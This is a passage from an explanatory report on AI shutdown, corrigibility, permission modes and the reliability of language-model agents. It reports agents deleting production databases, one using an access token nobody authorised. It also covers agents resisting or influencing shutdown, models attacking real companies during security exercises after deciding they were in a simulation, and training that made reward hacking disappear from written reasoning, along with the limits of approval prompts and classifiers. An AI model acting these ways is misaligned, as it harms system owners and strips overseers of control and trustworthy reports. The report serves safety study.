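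The agent must also keep trying every action in every state, which constant interruptions could prevent. The proof therefore relies on a button that sometimes fails at random, with a probability that falls over time. On one permitted schedule, the chance of failure is 1/√*n* after *n* visits to a state, or one in ten after 100 visits and one in 100 after 10,000. Such failures might be acceptable in a simulator, but hardly for an agent learning on actual life-support equipment.

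Orseau and Armstrong extended a weaker form of the result to an idealised agent that learns to act well in any deterministic environment a computer could simulate. This is a counterexample to the claim that every sufficiently intelligent agent must resist interruption. They did not know whether policy-search methods, which include those commonly used to train language models, could easily be made safe in the same way. Scheduled interruptions were another open problem, because an agent that knows it will be shut down at 2 am should prepare for it, as an agent running life support should before planned maintenance. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) points out that when several agents learn together, interruptions may also change the joint policy they learn.

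### Proposals from 2025 and 2026

*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) notes that the off-switch game covers only agents that already try to serve a person's interests. Building such an agent is an unsolved problem, so the paper instead offers a way to convert any goal into a version that accepts updates. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that an agent maximising a single stream of reward cannot meet all five of the shutdown requirements of Soares and colleagues in every environment of a broad class, which includes environments where the agent can rewrite its own reward. This result implies that no choice of numbers in a table like the one above could solve the problem in general.

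Some researchers would drop the requirement that an agent must not seek its own shutdown. Goldstein and Robinson (2024) argue in *Shutdown seeking AI* that a shutdown-seeking agent would press its off button once it could reach it, and do no further harm. Conitzer (2026), in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, describes a system that does useful work as a secondary goal and is confined so that it cannot reach the button while it is weak. If it becomes capable enough to escape, it shuts itself down. Soares and colleagues had warned that an agent unable to press its own button might deliberately do harm to make people press it, but Goldstein and Robinson consider this worry less serious.

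Conitzer's safeguard also assumes that developers will stop building stronger systems after one has shut itself down. Conitzer states this assumption openly, but *The Law of Stop* (2026) objects that no engineer can guarantee it. The design has a more basic drawback for a life-support plant, because a control program that shuts down as soon as it can is of little use to the crew.

The philosopher Elliott Thornley proposes making agents neutral about when shutdown happens. He had earlier proved that, under fairly standard assumptions about rational choice, an agent that prefers what it expects to happen if the shutdown button is not pressed will reliably try to prevent anyone from pressing it. Thorstad replies that the theorem describes an agent that nobody has asked to stop. He argues that a request is evidence that continuing would be harmful, so an agent that cares about people's preferences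 may then favour shutdown. The off-switch game uses the same reasoning, which Carey's faulty system would not follow.

*Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) describes an agent that has preferences only between courses of events that last equally long. For example, it prefers a good week of work to a bad week, but has no preference between a week and a year. Together with other conditions, this implies that the agent will not give up anything it values to make an earlier or later shutdown more likely.

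In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) trained agents towards this neutrality by penalising them for repeatedly choosing the same length. They then tested two language models in an unfamiliar setting where the models could pay to influence when shutdown occurred. Training cut the average probability of doing so by about half: Qwen's fell from 0.62 to 0.30, and Llama's dropped to 0.23 from 0.42. The share of prompts on which influencing shutdown was the most likely choice fell from more than half to 1% or less. Cullen and colleagues call this early evidence, and a probability of 0.30 is still far too high for an operator who needs the agent not to influence shutdown.

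Thorstad objects that neutrality makes agents less useful. In a simple game where pressing a button gives the agent more time to collect coins, a neutral agent presses it only about half the time, and its losses grow without limit as the extra time becomes more valuable. A life-support agent that was fully neutral about how long it ran would devote no resources to preventing its own breakdown, even from a failing power supply like the one that killed the microbes in NASA's water test. Its designers would need to teach it to protect itself against faults without resisting intervention by its operators.

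## Language-model agents that administer computer systems: permissions, interruption and stopping

Many system management agents now run on language models, programs trained on large amounts of text to predict how it continues. People use these agents to configure servers, repair databases and release new versions of software. The off-switch game concerns whether such an agent has a reason to let people stop it. In practice, operators also need to limit what the agent can do and interrupt it before it does damage.

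A language model only produces text. To turn one into an agent, developers connect it to tools, such as a program that runs commands. They also supply credentials, the passwords and access tokens that allow a command to change a real system. The agent then works in a loop:

1. An operator describes a job, such as finding out why a website is slow.
2. The model replies with a command, perhaps one that lists the running servers.
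3. The surrounding software checks whether the agent may run this command without asking. If so, it runs the command and adds the output to the record of the session.
4. The model reads the longer record and replies with the next command.
5. The loop ends when the model replies with an answer or a question instead of a command, or when someone interrupts it.

The cloud provider usually sees only the credentials, so it treats the agent's commands the same as the operator's.

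A language-model agent can compose its own commands, whereas NASA's water agent chose among procedures that people had written. Microsoft's Azure SRE Agent, which investigates and repairs faults in cloud systems, can run anything that a person could run with Azure's command-line tool. According to Microsoft, it may respond to the same symptom with a restart one time and extra capacity another, depending on the evidence. Operators can no longer learn what the agent might do by reading its procedures, so they rely much more on limits on its actions and on watching it work.

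### The deleted course database

On the evening of 26 February 2026, Alexey Grigorev was using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to move a website to Amazon's cloud service, AWS. About an hour after he started, the agent deleted the database behind DataTalks.Club, which offers free online courses. It held two and a half years of homework, projects and leaderboard entries. Grigorev described what happened in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More* and in an interview, Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*

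Grigorev managed his systems with Terraform, a tool that sets up servers, networks and databases from a written description. Terraform keeps a state file, a record of everything it has created. The "plan" command compares the description with the state file and lists the changes needed. The "apply" command makes those changes, and "destroy" deletes everything in the state file.

The new website needed five or six components. The agent advised setting it up as a separate Terraform project, but Grigorev added it to the existing one to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month. He had just changed laptops and left the state file, Terraform's record of the existing system, on the old one. Without it, Terraform planned to build about a hundred components from scratch. Grigorev noticed the long list, but the agent was already applying the plan because he had turned off its permission checks. By the time he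 cancelled the command, it had created some duplicate components.

Grigorev told the agent to leave alone the production system, which students were using, to delete only the duplicates, and to show him the list first. While it was deleting them, he fetched a compressed archive containing the old state file and pointed the agent to it so that it could compare the two sets of components. The agent unpacked the archive into the working folder, where the old state file replaced the current one without Grigorev noticing. The agent then proposed running "terraform destroy", which it described as "cleaner and simpler" than deleting components individually. Grigorev wrote that he did not stop it, and in the interview he recalled agreeing to it. He thought the command would delete only the duplicates.

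| Moment | What the state file listed | What "destroy" would delete |
|---|---|---|
| Before the first "apply" | Nothing | Nothing |
| After he cancelled "apply" | The duplicates | The duplicates |
| After the agent unpacked the archive | The production system | The production system |

This was a mode error of the kind that Sarter and Woods described in airliners. The command's effect depended on a configuration that the automation had changed while its operator was busy with something else. Grigorev teaches Terraform and knew what the command does, so better training in the tool would probably not have helped.

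The agent had communicated quite well up to that point. It had warned Grigorev against sharing the project, explained why Terraform planned to create so many resources, and announced the final command and given a reason for it. But nothing drew his attention to the replaced state file, which was the one fact he needed. Terraform normally lists what it is about to destroy and waits for confirmation. His timeline mentions an "auto-approve" command, an option that skips the confirmation.

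Terraform deleted the production system because the correct state file arrived during the clean-up. Fortune (2026) traced the deletion to a small setup mistake on the new laptop. The missing state file started the trouble, but on its own it led only to duplicates.

Grigorev could not undo any of this himself. AWS had backed up the database at 2 am, so he expected to lose less than a day's data, but the backups had disappeared along with the database. He upgraded to a support plan that added about 10% to his bill, and AWS staff found a copy that he could not see from his account. They restored the database, which had 1,943,200 rows in one table, 24 hours after the deletion.

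Grigorev then moved the state file to shared online storage, turned on deletion protection in both Terraform and AWS, and set up backups that would survive the deletion of the database. Every night a program restores the latest automatic backup to a new database and runs a query to check that the restored database works. He also stopped letting the agent run Terraform commands. It may draft a plan, but he reviews the plan and runs the commands himself.

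He decided against separate AWS accounts for testing and production because he works alone and thought it would be too much extra work. But he told Rootly that for anything serious, an agent should have no way to reach the production system. A capable model that finds one command blocked may write a program that does the same thing.

### Permission modes

A permission mode determines which actions an agent may take without asking. Anthropic documents six modes for Claude Code. Grigorev's agent was running without permission checks, which corresponds to the mode in the last row of the table.

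| Mode | What the agent can do without asking |
|---|---|
| Plan | Read files and explore, but not edit the source code until a person approves its plan |
| Manual | Read files, but ask before most edits, commands and network access |
| Accept edits | Also edit files and run common file commands inside the working folder |
| Auto | Take actions that a second model, the classifier, allows |
| Don't ask | Take actions that need no approval or that the user approved in advance; the software refuses the rest |
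| Bypass permissions | Almost anything |

Users can also write deny rules, which block particular actions in every mode.

In current versions, interactive sessions start in auto mode unless the user or an administrator has chosen otherwise. The classifier blocks dozens of kinds of action by default, including production releases, mass deletion of cloud storage and "terraform destroy", so it would probably have interrupted Grigorev's agent. But a user can clear many of these blocks by naming the action and the specific thing that makes it dangerous, and Grigorev might have done so because he believed he knew what the command would delete.

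The classifier may also lack information it needs to judge a command. When Claude Code sends it a request directly, the software leaves out the output of earlier commands so that hostile text in a file or web page cannot influence the decision. A classifier that works this way receives the agent's request to run "destroy", but not any list Terraform has printed of what the command would delete.

Microsoft's agent has three modes. In ReadOnly mode it only monitors, in Review mode it proposes actions for a person to approve, and in Autonomous mode it acts alone. Microsoft recommends Review for production incidents and security alerts, and Autonomous for incidents on test systems, daily health checks and cost reports. It advises new users to start with Review, watch the agent's recommendations for two to four weeks, and switch a task to Autonomous if they consistently approve its proposals.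 This method depends on people reading the proposals before they approve them. Freed and colleagues had suggested a similar progression for spacecraft software.

Permission modes can cause mode errors. Claude Code displays the current mode in a status bar, and pressing Shift+Tab switches to the next. But when a plan is waiting for approval, the same keys approve the plan. A user who has enabled bypass mode also passes through it on the way to auto mode. Auto mode can also pause without the user changing it. After the classifier has blocked three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, the software goes back to asking the user. This is cautious, but a user who has left the agent to work overnight may return to find it waiting for an answer.

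Many operators also set limits by telling the agent what not to do. In July 2025, an agent made by the software company Replit deleted investor Jason Lemkin's production data, although he had ordered a freeze on changes. Fortune (2025) reported that Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced automatic separation of test and production databases, better ways to restore earlier versions, and a mode in which the agent can only plan.

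A language model receives an order to freeze changes as ordinary text in the session record. Claude Code's classifier now treats instructions such as "don't push" as a reason to block matching actions. However, it rereads the record each time, and the instruction can disappear when the software condenses a long record to save space. Anthropic recommends a deny rule for any limit that must hold. KAoS enforced its policies outside the agent's reasoning for the same reason.

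### Why approval prompts lose their value

An approval prompt protects a system only if the person answering it would refuse a dangerous command. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approved 97% of the permission prompts in Claude Code. A high rate is expected because most commands are harmless. But users rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented for a whole piece of work, which suggests that they read plans more carefully than individual commands.

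Anthropic tested whether people would refuse a clearly dangerous command by having 1,053 paid professional testers work on coding tasks in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what was being measured. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one prompt with a dangerous command. Only 143 testers refused it, while auto mode's classifier blocked 937 of the same commands.

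| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Requiring approval from both the tester and the classifier would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the classifier stopped alone. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

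A rough calculation suggests that approval then barely lowers the chance that a command is dangerous. Suppose that one command in 1,000 is dangerous, and that people approve 97% of safe commands and 86.4% of dangerous ones, as the testers did. About 0.89 in 1,000 approved commands would still be dangerous, or 0.98 at the refusal rate seen after 50 prompts. In the off-switch game, an agent gains nothing by deferring to a person whose decisions carry no information, and a person who approves nearly everything provides hardly any. The same problem affects Microsoft's advice, because a month of consistent approvals may mean either that the agent is reliable or that the reviewer has stopped reading the prompts.

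Permission prompts can also lead people to turn off the checks. Anthropic found that 62% of users had used bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions started in bypass mode.

The experiment probably understates how carefully people review commands on their own systems, since the testers were risking nothing of their own. Anthropic also has an interest in showing that its product works. It compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged, and found a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users had chosen their own modes, and some may have kept manual approval for their riskiest work.

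The programmer Simon Willison (2026) agreed that constant approval requests do not make people behave safely, but noted that auto mode would still let 11% of the dangerous commands through. He was more worried about prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions for the agent in material it reads. Anthropic commissioned an outside test in which all 720 such attacks on its latest models in auto mode failed, but Willison wanted more independent confirmation. He preferred to run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm.

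Less obvious dangers may be much harder to catch. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes an outside test of an earlier version of auto mode in 128 ambiguous server administration situations. The classifier missed 81% of the actions it should have stopped, and many risky changes bypassed it because the agent made them by editing files. The commands that Anthropic's testers and classifier reviewed, by contrast, were clearly dangerous. Grigorev's case was more ambiguous, because the command would have been reasonable with a different state file.

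Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. This advice is compatible with the testers' poor results if such reviews are rare and cover a whole plan, since checking one list of deletions a week is a different task from answering the hundredth prompt of the day. But the 39% rejection rate for plans is weak evidence that people would catch a dangerous one, because users may reject a plan simply because they prefer another approach.

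### How people supervise a coding agent

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how people used Claude Code in late 2025 and early 2026, before auto mode became the default. At that time, users had to approve most actions unless they changed the settings. Users with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%.

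Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often. In the study, a turn lasted from when the agent started working until it finished, asked a question or was interrupted. Users with about ten sessions interrupted around 5% of turns, and more experienced users around 9%. Anthropic concluded that people move from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when necessary. This resembles supervisory monitoring, though usually over much shorter periods. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, whereas engineers checked NASA's water agent about every six hours.

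A higher interruption rate may have causes other than closer attention. Anthropic acknowledged that experienced users may give the agent harder tasks, which need more correction. New users can also refuse an action at the prompt, so they have less need to interrupt. And if automatic approval makes turns longer, users have more chances to interrupt each one. The Decoder read the same figures as showing that experienced users don't intervene much more often. The study did not measure whether people interrupted in time to prevent harm.

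Between October 2025 and January 2026, the length that only one turn in 1,000 exceeded rose from under 25 minutes to over 45. Among Anthropic's own staff, who probably knew the agent unusually well, the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

The agent also limited its own autonomy by asking questions. In a sample of 500,000 sessions, it stopped for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and on complex tasks it stopped more often than people interrupted it. It most often stopped to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops). It also stopped to clarify a vague or incomplete request (13%) and to get approval before acting (11%). People most often interrupted to supply missing technical information or a correction (32% of interruptions),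 or because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%).

An agent that asks when it is unsure saves its operator from watching for every problem. But Anthropic could not tell whether the agent stopped at the right moments or asked unnecessary questions. Grigorev's agent showed no doubt about the command that did the damage. The figures may also have changed since the study, because auto mode encourages the agent to keep working instead of asking clarifying questions.

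Anthropic sampled 998,481 tool calls (single uses of a tool) from agents that its customers had built. About 80% appeared to come from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73% appeared to involve a person in some way. People were involved in 87% of the calls on the simplest tasks but 67% of those on highly complex ones. In the sample, 0.8% of actions, or about 8,000, appeared irreversible. Claude itself made all these classifications, and Anthropic found that it tended to overestimate human involvement.

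Anthropic argued that regulators should ask whether people can monitor an agent and intervene effectively, rather than require a person to approve every action. Anthropic sells agents and would benefit from such a policy, but the experiment with the 1,053 testers supports its argument. An intervention may still come too late, or leave the system in a worse condition than before.

### Stopping without undoing

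The first Terraform command stopped when Grigorev cancelled it, but by then it had created some components and not others, so the system matched neither the old design nor the new one. Stopping it left a new and more delicate job, finding and removing the duplicates, and that work ended with the loss of the database.

Half-finished changes can do harm even if nobody makes another mistake. Suppose an agent is moving customer records to a new database in batches, copying each batch and then deleting it from the old database. If the operator stops the agent halfway, the website will be missing half of the customers whichever database it uses, so it may be safer to let the agent finish. A better procedure would be to copy all the records, check the copy, switch the website over and delete the old records a week later. The operator could then stop the agent at almost any point before the deletion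 without losing anything.

Databases offer some protection through transactions, which group changes so that either all take effect or none do. If an agent stops partway through a transaction, the database discards the unfinished changes. But a transaction in one database normally cannot cancel an email the agent has sent or restore a server it has deleted. An agent that administers servers therefore needs regular records of the whole system's state, like those of NASA's water agent, kept where its commands cannot erase them.

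Agents can complete some actions before anyone can react. On 24 April 2026, the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small software company. Its founder, Jer Crane, said that a single request had removed the database and its backups, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, which reported that the deletion took nine seconds.

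*Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, by Abdelwahab, gives the account of Railway, which hosted the database. The agent was trying to fix an unrelated problem when it found an access token on the user's computer and used it to request the deletion, though nobody had told it to delete anything. The token gave access to the whole account, although tokens with narrower access were available. Abdelwahab conceded that Railway's design had not made it obvious which kind to choose.

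A person who deleted the same data through Railway's website would have had 48 hours to undo it, but the programming interface that the agent used deleted data immediately. Railway recovered the data, extended the 48-hour delay to deletions through that interface, and also delayed the deletion of backups. These changes give operators two days to discover a loss, even if nobody predicted the agent's mistake or noticed it within seconds.

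Companies that run many agents at once also need a way to halt them from one place. *Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, November 2026) describes a central system that can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. OpenAI had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. It now trains its frontier models without live internet access.

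The 35 seconds start when someone gives the order, so they don't include the time taken to notice a problem. The PocketOS deletion took about a quarter as long. Stopping a model's output prevents new commands but does not reverse those it has already sent. A fast halt is therefore much more useful when combined with limits on what the model can reach before it stops, such as having no internet access.

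### Legal requirements and a technical specification

The European Union's AI Act makes human oversight a legal requirement for systems that it classifies as high-risk. Under Article 14, providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people responsible must be able to:

- understand the system's capacities and limitations, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance;
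- stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or interrupt the system with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

The first and third items depend largely on communicativeness, and the last two on controllability. The second is relevant to approval prompts that people accept out of habit. Article 14 requires oversight to match the system's risks, level of autonomy and context of use. It does not require a person to approve every action. It also requires that the system can be stopped in a safe state, which an ordinary interrupt key may not achieve because it can leave a job half done.

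For infrastructure, the high-risk category covers AI systems intended as safety components in managing and operating critical digital infrastructure or road traffic, or in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. The Act's introductory text lists systems that monitor water pressure and systems that control fire alarms in cloud computing centres as examples, and excludes components intended solely for cybersecurity. An agent that maintains a course website would not normally qualify. An agent that restarts servers in a large data centre is harder to classify, because it may manage critical infrastructure without being a safety component.

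These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment called the Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026). They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses that the Act lists individually, including critical infrastructure, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in certain products already covered by EU safety laws, such as lifts and toys.

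Engineers can also use ISO/IEC TS 8200 (2024), an international technical specification on the controllability of automated AI systems. Unlike the Act, it is voluntary. It covers how to observe a system's state and changes of state, how to transfer control and what resources that takes, how to handle uncertainty during the transfer, and how to test all of this. Article 14 requires that a person be able to intervene, while the specification covers the handover itself in more detail. Grigorev had trouble during such a handover. He could stop the agent, but when he told it to continue, he no longer knew which system its next command would affect.

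## Language-model agents: how repeatable their behaviour is and how truthfully they report it

Permission modes and stop commands limit the harm an agent can do. Operators also need to know what the agent is likely to do and whether they can trust its account of what it did. Suppose an agent frees up space on a company's servers every night and writes a report. Its operator might ask whether it will handle the same full disk the same way next time, whether anyone can predict which nights will go wrong, and whether the report matches what it deleted.

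An agent can behave repeatably without being able to predict its own failures or report its actions truthfully, and the same holds for each of the other two abilities. An agent that deletes the same wrong folder every night is repeatable. Another may vary its method from night to night but predict quite accurately when it is likely to fail. Either agent could leave a deletion out of its report.

### Repeating the same task

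A language model gives each possible next word a probability, and the software that runs it usually picks among the likely ones at random. Developers can often make the software always pick the most probable word by setting a number called the temperature to zero. Runs can still differ, because rounding errors depend on the order of the arithmetic, which can change with how many other requests the server is handling. A tiny difference in rounding can change which of two almost equally probable words is picked, and the agent may then issue different commands.

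Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, ran each task five times to measure how much agents vary. Their main measure is outcome consistency. If *p* is the share of runs of a task that succeed, the task scores (2*p* − 1)², and the agent's score is the average over all tasks.

| Successful runs out of five | Score for the task |
|---|---|
| 5 or 0 | 1 |
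| 4 or 1 | 0.36 |
| 3 or 2 | 0.04 |

In one example, an airline's agent approves three of five identical refund requests and denies the other two. If approval is correct, the success rate *p* is 0.6 and the score is (1.2 − 1)² = 0.04. An agent that always fails gets the same score as one that always succeeds, because the measure is meant to be independent of skill.

Two agents with the same success rate can therefore have very different scores. An agent that always succeeds at six tasks out of ten and always fails at the other four scores 1, while one that succeeds on six runs out of ten at every task scores 0.04. An operator could give the first agent the six tasks it can do and do the rest by hand, but would have to check everything the second agent did.

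With only five runs per task, an erratic agent looks somewhat steadier than it is. If an agent had a 50% chance of success on every task, its consistency score would approach 0 over many runs but average 0.2 over five, because it would get some tasks mostly right or mostly wrong by luck.

An agent can reach the same outcome through different actions, much as Remote Agent's goals made its results easier to foresee than its commands. Rabanser and colleagues therefore also compared the actions in each pair of runs, with separate scores for how often each type occurred and for their order. Order matters to an engineer who has to undo the work halfway through. Suppose a coding agent reads a file, edits it and runs a test, and next time reads, tests and then edits. Both runs contain the same mix of actions, so they score 1 on frequency. Turning one sequence into the other takes two changes out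 of three steps, so they score 1 − 2/3, or about 0.33, on order.

Another measure covers cost. Rabanser and colleagues describe a data-analysis agent that might use 1,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process) on one run and 50,000 on another run of the same request. Even if the answers were equally good, such an agent would be hard to budget for.

### Foretelling failure

Rabanser and colleagues use "predictability" more narrowly than cockpit or spacecraft designers do. They mean whether the agent's stated confidence indicates how well it has done, so that a user can choose to accept the result, check it or take over.

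An agent's stated confidence can be assessed for calibration and discrimination. Calibration measures whether confidence matches the success rate, so that an agent succeeds on about 80% of the tasks to which it assigns 80% confidence. Discrimination measures whether the agent gives higher confidence on its successes than on its failures. The Brier score combines the two. It is defined here as 1 minus the average of (*c* − *y*)², where *c* is the confidence and *y* is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure.

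The combined score can mislead an operator. In an example of our own, two agents each attempt ten tasks and succeed at eight.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence on its eight successes | 80% | 99% |
| Confidence on its two failures | 80% | 90% |
| Average confidence, compared with 80% success | 80% | 97% |
| Brier score | 0.84 | 0.84 |

Agent A is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence does not help an operator find the two failures. Agent B is overconfident, but an operator who checked every result given less than 95% confidence would catch both failures and could skip the other eight results. B is much better for an operator with little time, although the two agents' scores are equal to two decimal places.

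Rabanser and colleagues asked each agent for its confidence only after it had finished. An operator could still use that estimate to stop a faulty draft from going out, but would need it before the agent ran a command that deletes a database.

### Fifteen models in two years

The study tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two sets of tasks. GAIA has 165 questions for a general assistant, which require web browsing, file handling and several steps of reasoning. In τ-bench, the agent deals with simulated airline customers and can change or cancel bookings and issue refunds. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of its 50 airline tasks because earlier research had found errors in the other 24.

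They also tested robustness by rewording the instructions, changing the format of the data and making some of the agents' tools fail. They averaged robustness, consistency and predictability into an overall reliability score. That score rose only slightly over the two years, although the models became much more accurate. It improved moderately on the airline tasks and barely on GAIA.

| Property | What happened across the models |
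|---|---|
| Same outcome on repeated runs | Low throughout, with little improvement |
| Same actions on repeated runs | The mix of actions was much steadier than their order |
| Calibration | Clearly better in recent models |
| Discrimination | Generally better on airline tasks, but no better on GAIA and worse in some of the newest models |
| Coping with failed tools and changed formats | Already good in most models |
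| Coping with reworded instructions | Very uneven, with modest gains in the newest models |
| Keeping to the rules on airline tasks | Far fewer violations in recent models; wrong charges and refunds were the most common |

Smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones, or more so. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more because they can solve a problem in more ways. The sensitivity to wording is a problem for teams of operators, since two colleagues who want the same thing will rarely phrase it identically. It is also surprising, because the same models still performed well when a tool stopped responding.

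The models that Rabanser and colleagues tested were far from perfectly accurate. They accept that an agent that never fails is also perfectly consistent, but this does not yet answer concerns about reliability, even if models are improving. The shortfall matters more when a task is repeated. An agent with a 90% chance of succeeding at a nightly job has only a 48% chance of getting through a week without a failure, if each night is independent. Rabanser and colleagues argue that such an agent may be a useful assistant to someone who reviews its work but is unacceptable if it works unattended.

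Neither set of tasks involves administering servers, and each agent used only one surrounding program, which may have affected its scores. Rabanser and colleagues set the temperature to zero where providers allowed it, so agents running at the usual settings may vary more. Companies have since released stronger models. The results support the claim that accuracy and reliability can improve at different speeds more strongly than they support any estimate of how reliable the latest agents are.

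### Systematic and incoherent errors

If an agent fails one time in ten, it matters to the operator whether it always fails in the same way. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, divided models' errors into a systematic part, called bias, and a part that varies from run to run, called variance:

error = bias² + variance.

"Error-incoherence" is the share of error that comes from variance. It ranges from 0, when all the errors are systematic, to 1, when they are all inconsistent.

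For coding tasks, error-incoherence was calculated from which automatic tests an agent's program passed. Suppose there are ten tests and an agent fails one in ten on average. If it always fails the same test, the variance and error-incoherence are both zero. If each test instead has a 10% chance of failing on each run, the average error per test is still 0.1. Each test's average pass rate is 0.9, which is 0.1 below a perfect score, so the squared bias is 0.1² = 0.01. The other 0.09 of the error is variance, so error-incoherence is 0.09/0.1 = 0.9.

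Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety, usually collecting at least 30 answers to each question. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the larger the share of their errors that came from variance. To account for harder questions taking longer, the researchers also split the answers to each question at the median length. Variance still made up a larger share of the errors in the longer half, while accuracy hardly differed between the halves.

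Model size had a less regular effect. Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors overall. On easy questions, the share of errors that were incoherent fell as model size increased. On the hardest questions, it tended to rise, although this trend was noisy.

Because error-incoherence is a share, it can rise even as an agent becomes steadier in absolute terms. In the programming example, an agent that improved from a 90% to a 99% chance of passing each test would have higher outcome consistency, but its error-incoherence would also rise, from 0.9 to 0.99. An operator deciding whether to trust an agent with a job needs the absolute measure, outcome consistency.

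The division between incoherent and systematic errors is more useful for choosing a remedy. Incoherent errors are hard to foresee but can be reduced by comparing several attempts, and Hägele and colleagues found that combining answers reduced error-incoherence. If an agent has an 80% chance of answering any yes-or-no question correctly on each independent attempt, the majority of five attempts will be right about 94% of the time. If it is always right on 80% of questions and always wrong on the rest, five attempts will agree with each other and still be right only 80% of the time. Agreement between runs is therefore poor evidence against a systematic mistake. An operator also cannot try a deletion five times, though the agent could draft five plans for it to compare.

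Hägele and colleagues expected failures of very capable AI to look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. They tested models from 2025 on tasks with a known correct answer. An agent that works for many hours on a real system can also make a mistake early and stick to it.

### Conditions that nobody had tested

*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) is Anthropic's analysis of four cases in which its models broke into real computer systems during security exercises. In each, the model's instructions ruled out internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. The runs lasted about 10 to 34 hours.

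The models found considerable evidence that their surroundings were real, but discounted it. A research model tested at length whether the internet it could reach was genuine, then concluded that it was working in a complete replica. Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation. When Anthropic showed the same outputs one at a time to separate copies of Mythos 5, without the preceding work, the copies were much more likely to recognise a real system. The evidence was clear enough, so the problem lay in how the model interpreted it during a task.

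In these incidents, the agent was wrong about its own situation, and its instructions supported the mistake. Airline pilots get into similar trouble when they are wrong about the automation's mode. An operator who wrongly tells an agent that it is working on a test system may make it less careful. Anthropic believes the incidents would not have happened if the exercises had been cut off from the internet as intended.

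The cases don't fit neatly into either of Hägele and colleagues' categories. One model, Claude Opus 4.7, attacked the same real company in four runs, which looks systematic. It recognised that the company was real but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. The research model, by contrast, eventually realised that its target was real and stopped. When Anthropic reran it from points in the record of that run, it usually continued the attack, so an investigator who had seen only the original run would have thought the model safer than it was.

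Anthropic's tests before release had not predicted any of this. They had not included a security exercise that gave mixed signals about whether it was real and could not be solved within its limits. After the incidents, Anthropic built such an exercise, and Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in about 30%.

Those percentages are hard to apply to real systems. The newer models did harm only after writing that their environment was a simulation, which was true. On a real network they might have stopped, or they might have wrongly concluded the same thing. A safe test of whether an agent can tell a real system from a simulation has to be a simulation, so a model that correctly identifies the simulation looks much the same as one that assumes everything is a test.

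### Penalising what an agent writes

Many models write out their reasoning before they act or answer. This text, called a chain of thought, can show an operator things that the final report leaves out. Developers may be tempted to train a model to reason more acceptably, and a mistake at Google gives some indication of what can happen when they do.

A model that is rewarded for completing tasks during training may learn to earn the reward through a shortcut its developers did not intend, such as changing a test so that a faulty program passes. Researchers call this reward hacking. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a reward-hacking penalty to the model's written reasoning. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives more detail in a passage that Cheng (2026) quotes in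 *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. The run was small and did not contribute to any released model.

| Measure | Change during the run |
|---|---|
| Features of solutions associated with shortcuts | Up 26% |
| Words about shortcuts in the reasoning | Down 61% |
| Share of shortcuts taken without mention | Up from 11.2% to 36.4% |

The behaviour got worse, but anyone who followed only the wording of the reasoning would have seen a large improvement. If the features of the solutions are a fair guide to the number of shortcuts, that number rose from 100 at the start to 126 by the end. The number of silent shortcuts rose from about 11 to about 46.

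An example with invented numbers shows how training can produce this result. Suppose a shortcut earns 1 point and an honest attempt earns 0.6 on average, because it sometimes fails. If the developers subtract 0.5 whenever the reasoning mentions a shortcut, an openly described shortcut earns 0.5, which is less than honest work, but an unmentioned one still earns 1. Training strengthens whatever earns the most, so it favours taking the shortcut and leaving it out of the reasoning, even if the model never plans to deceive.

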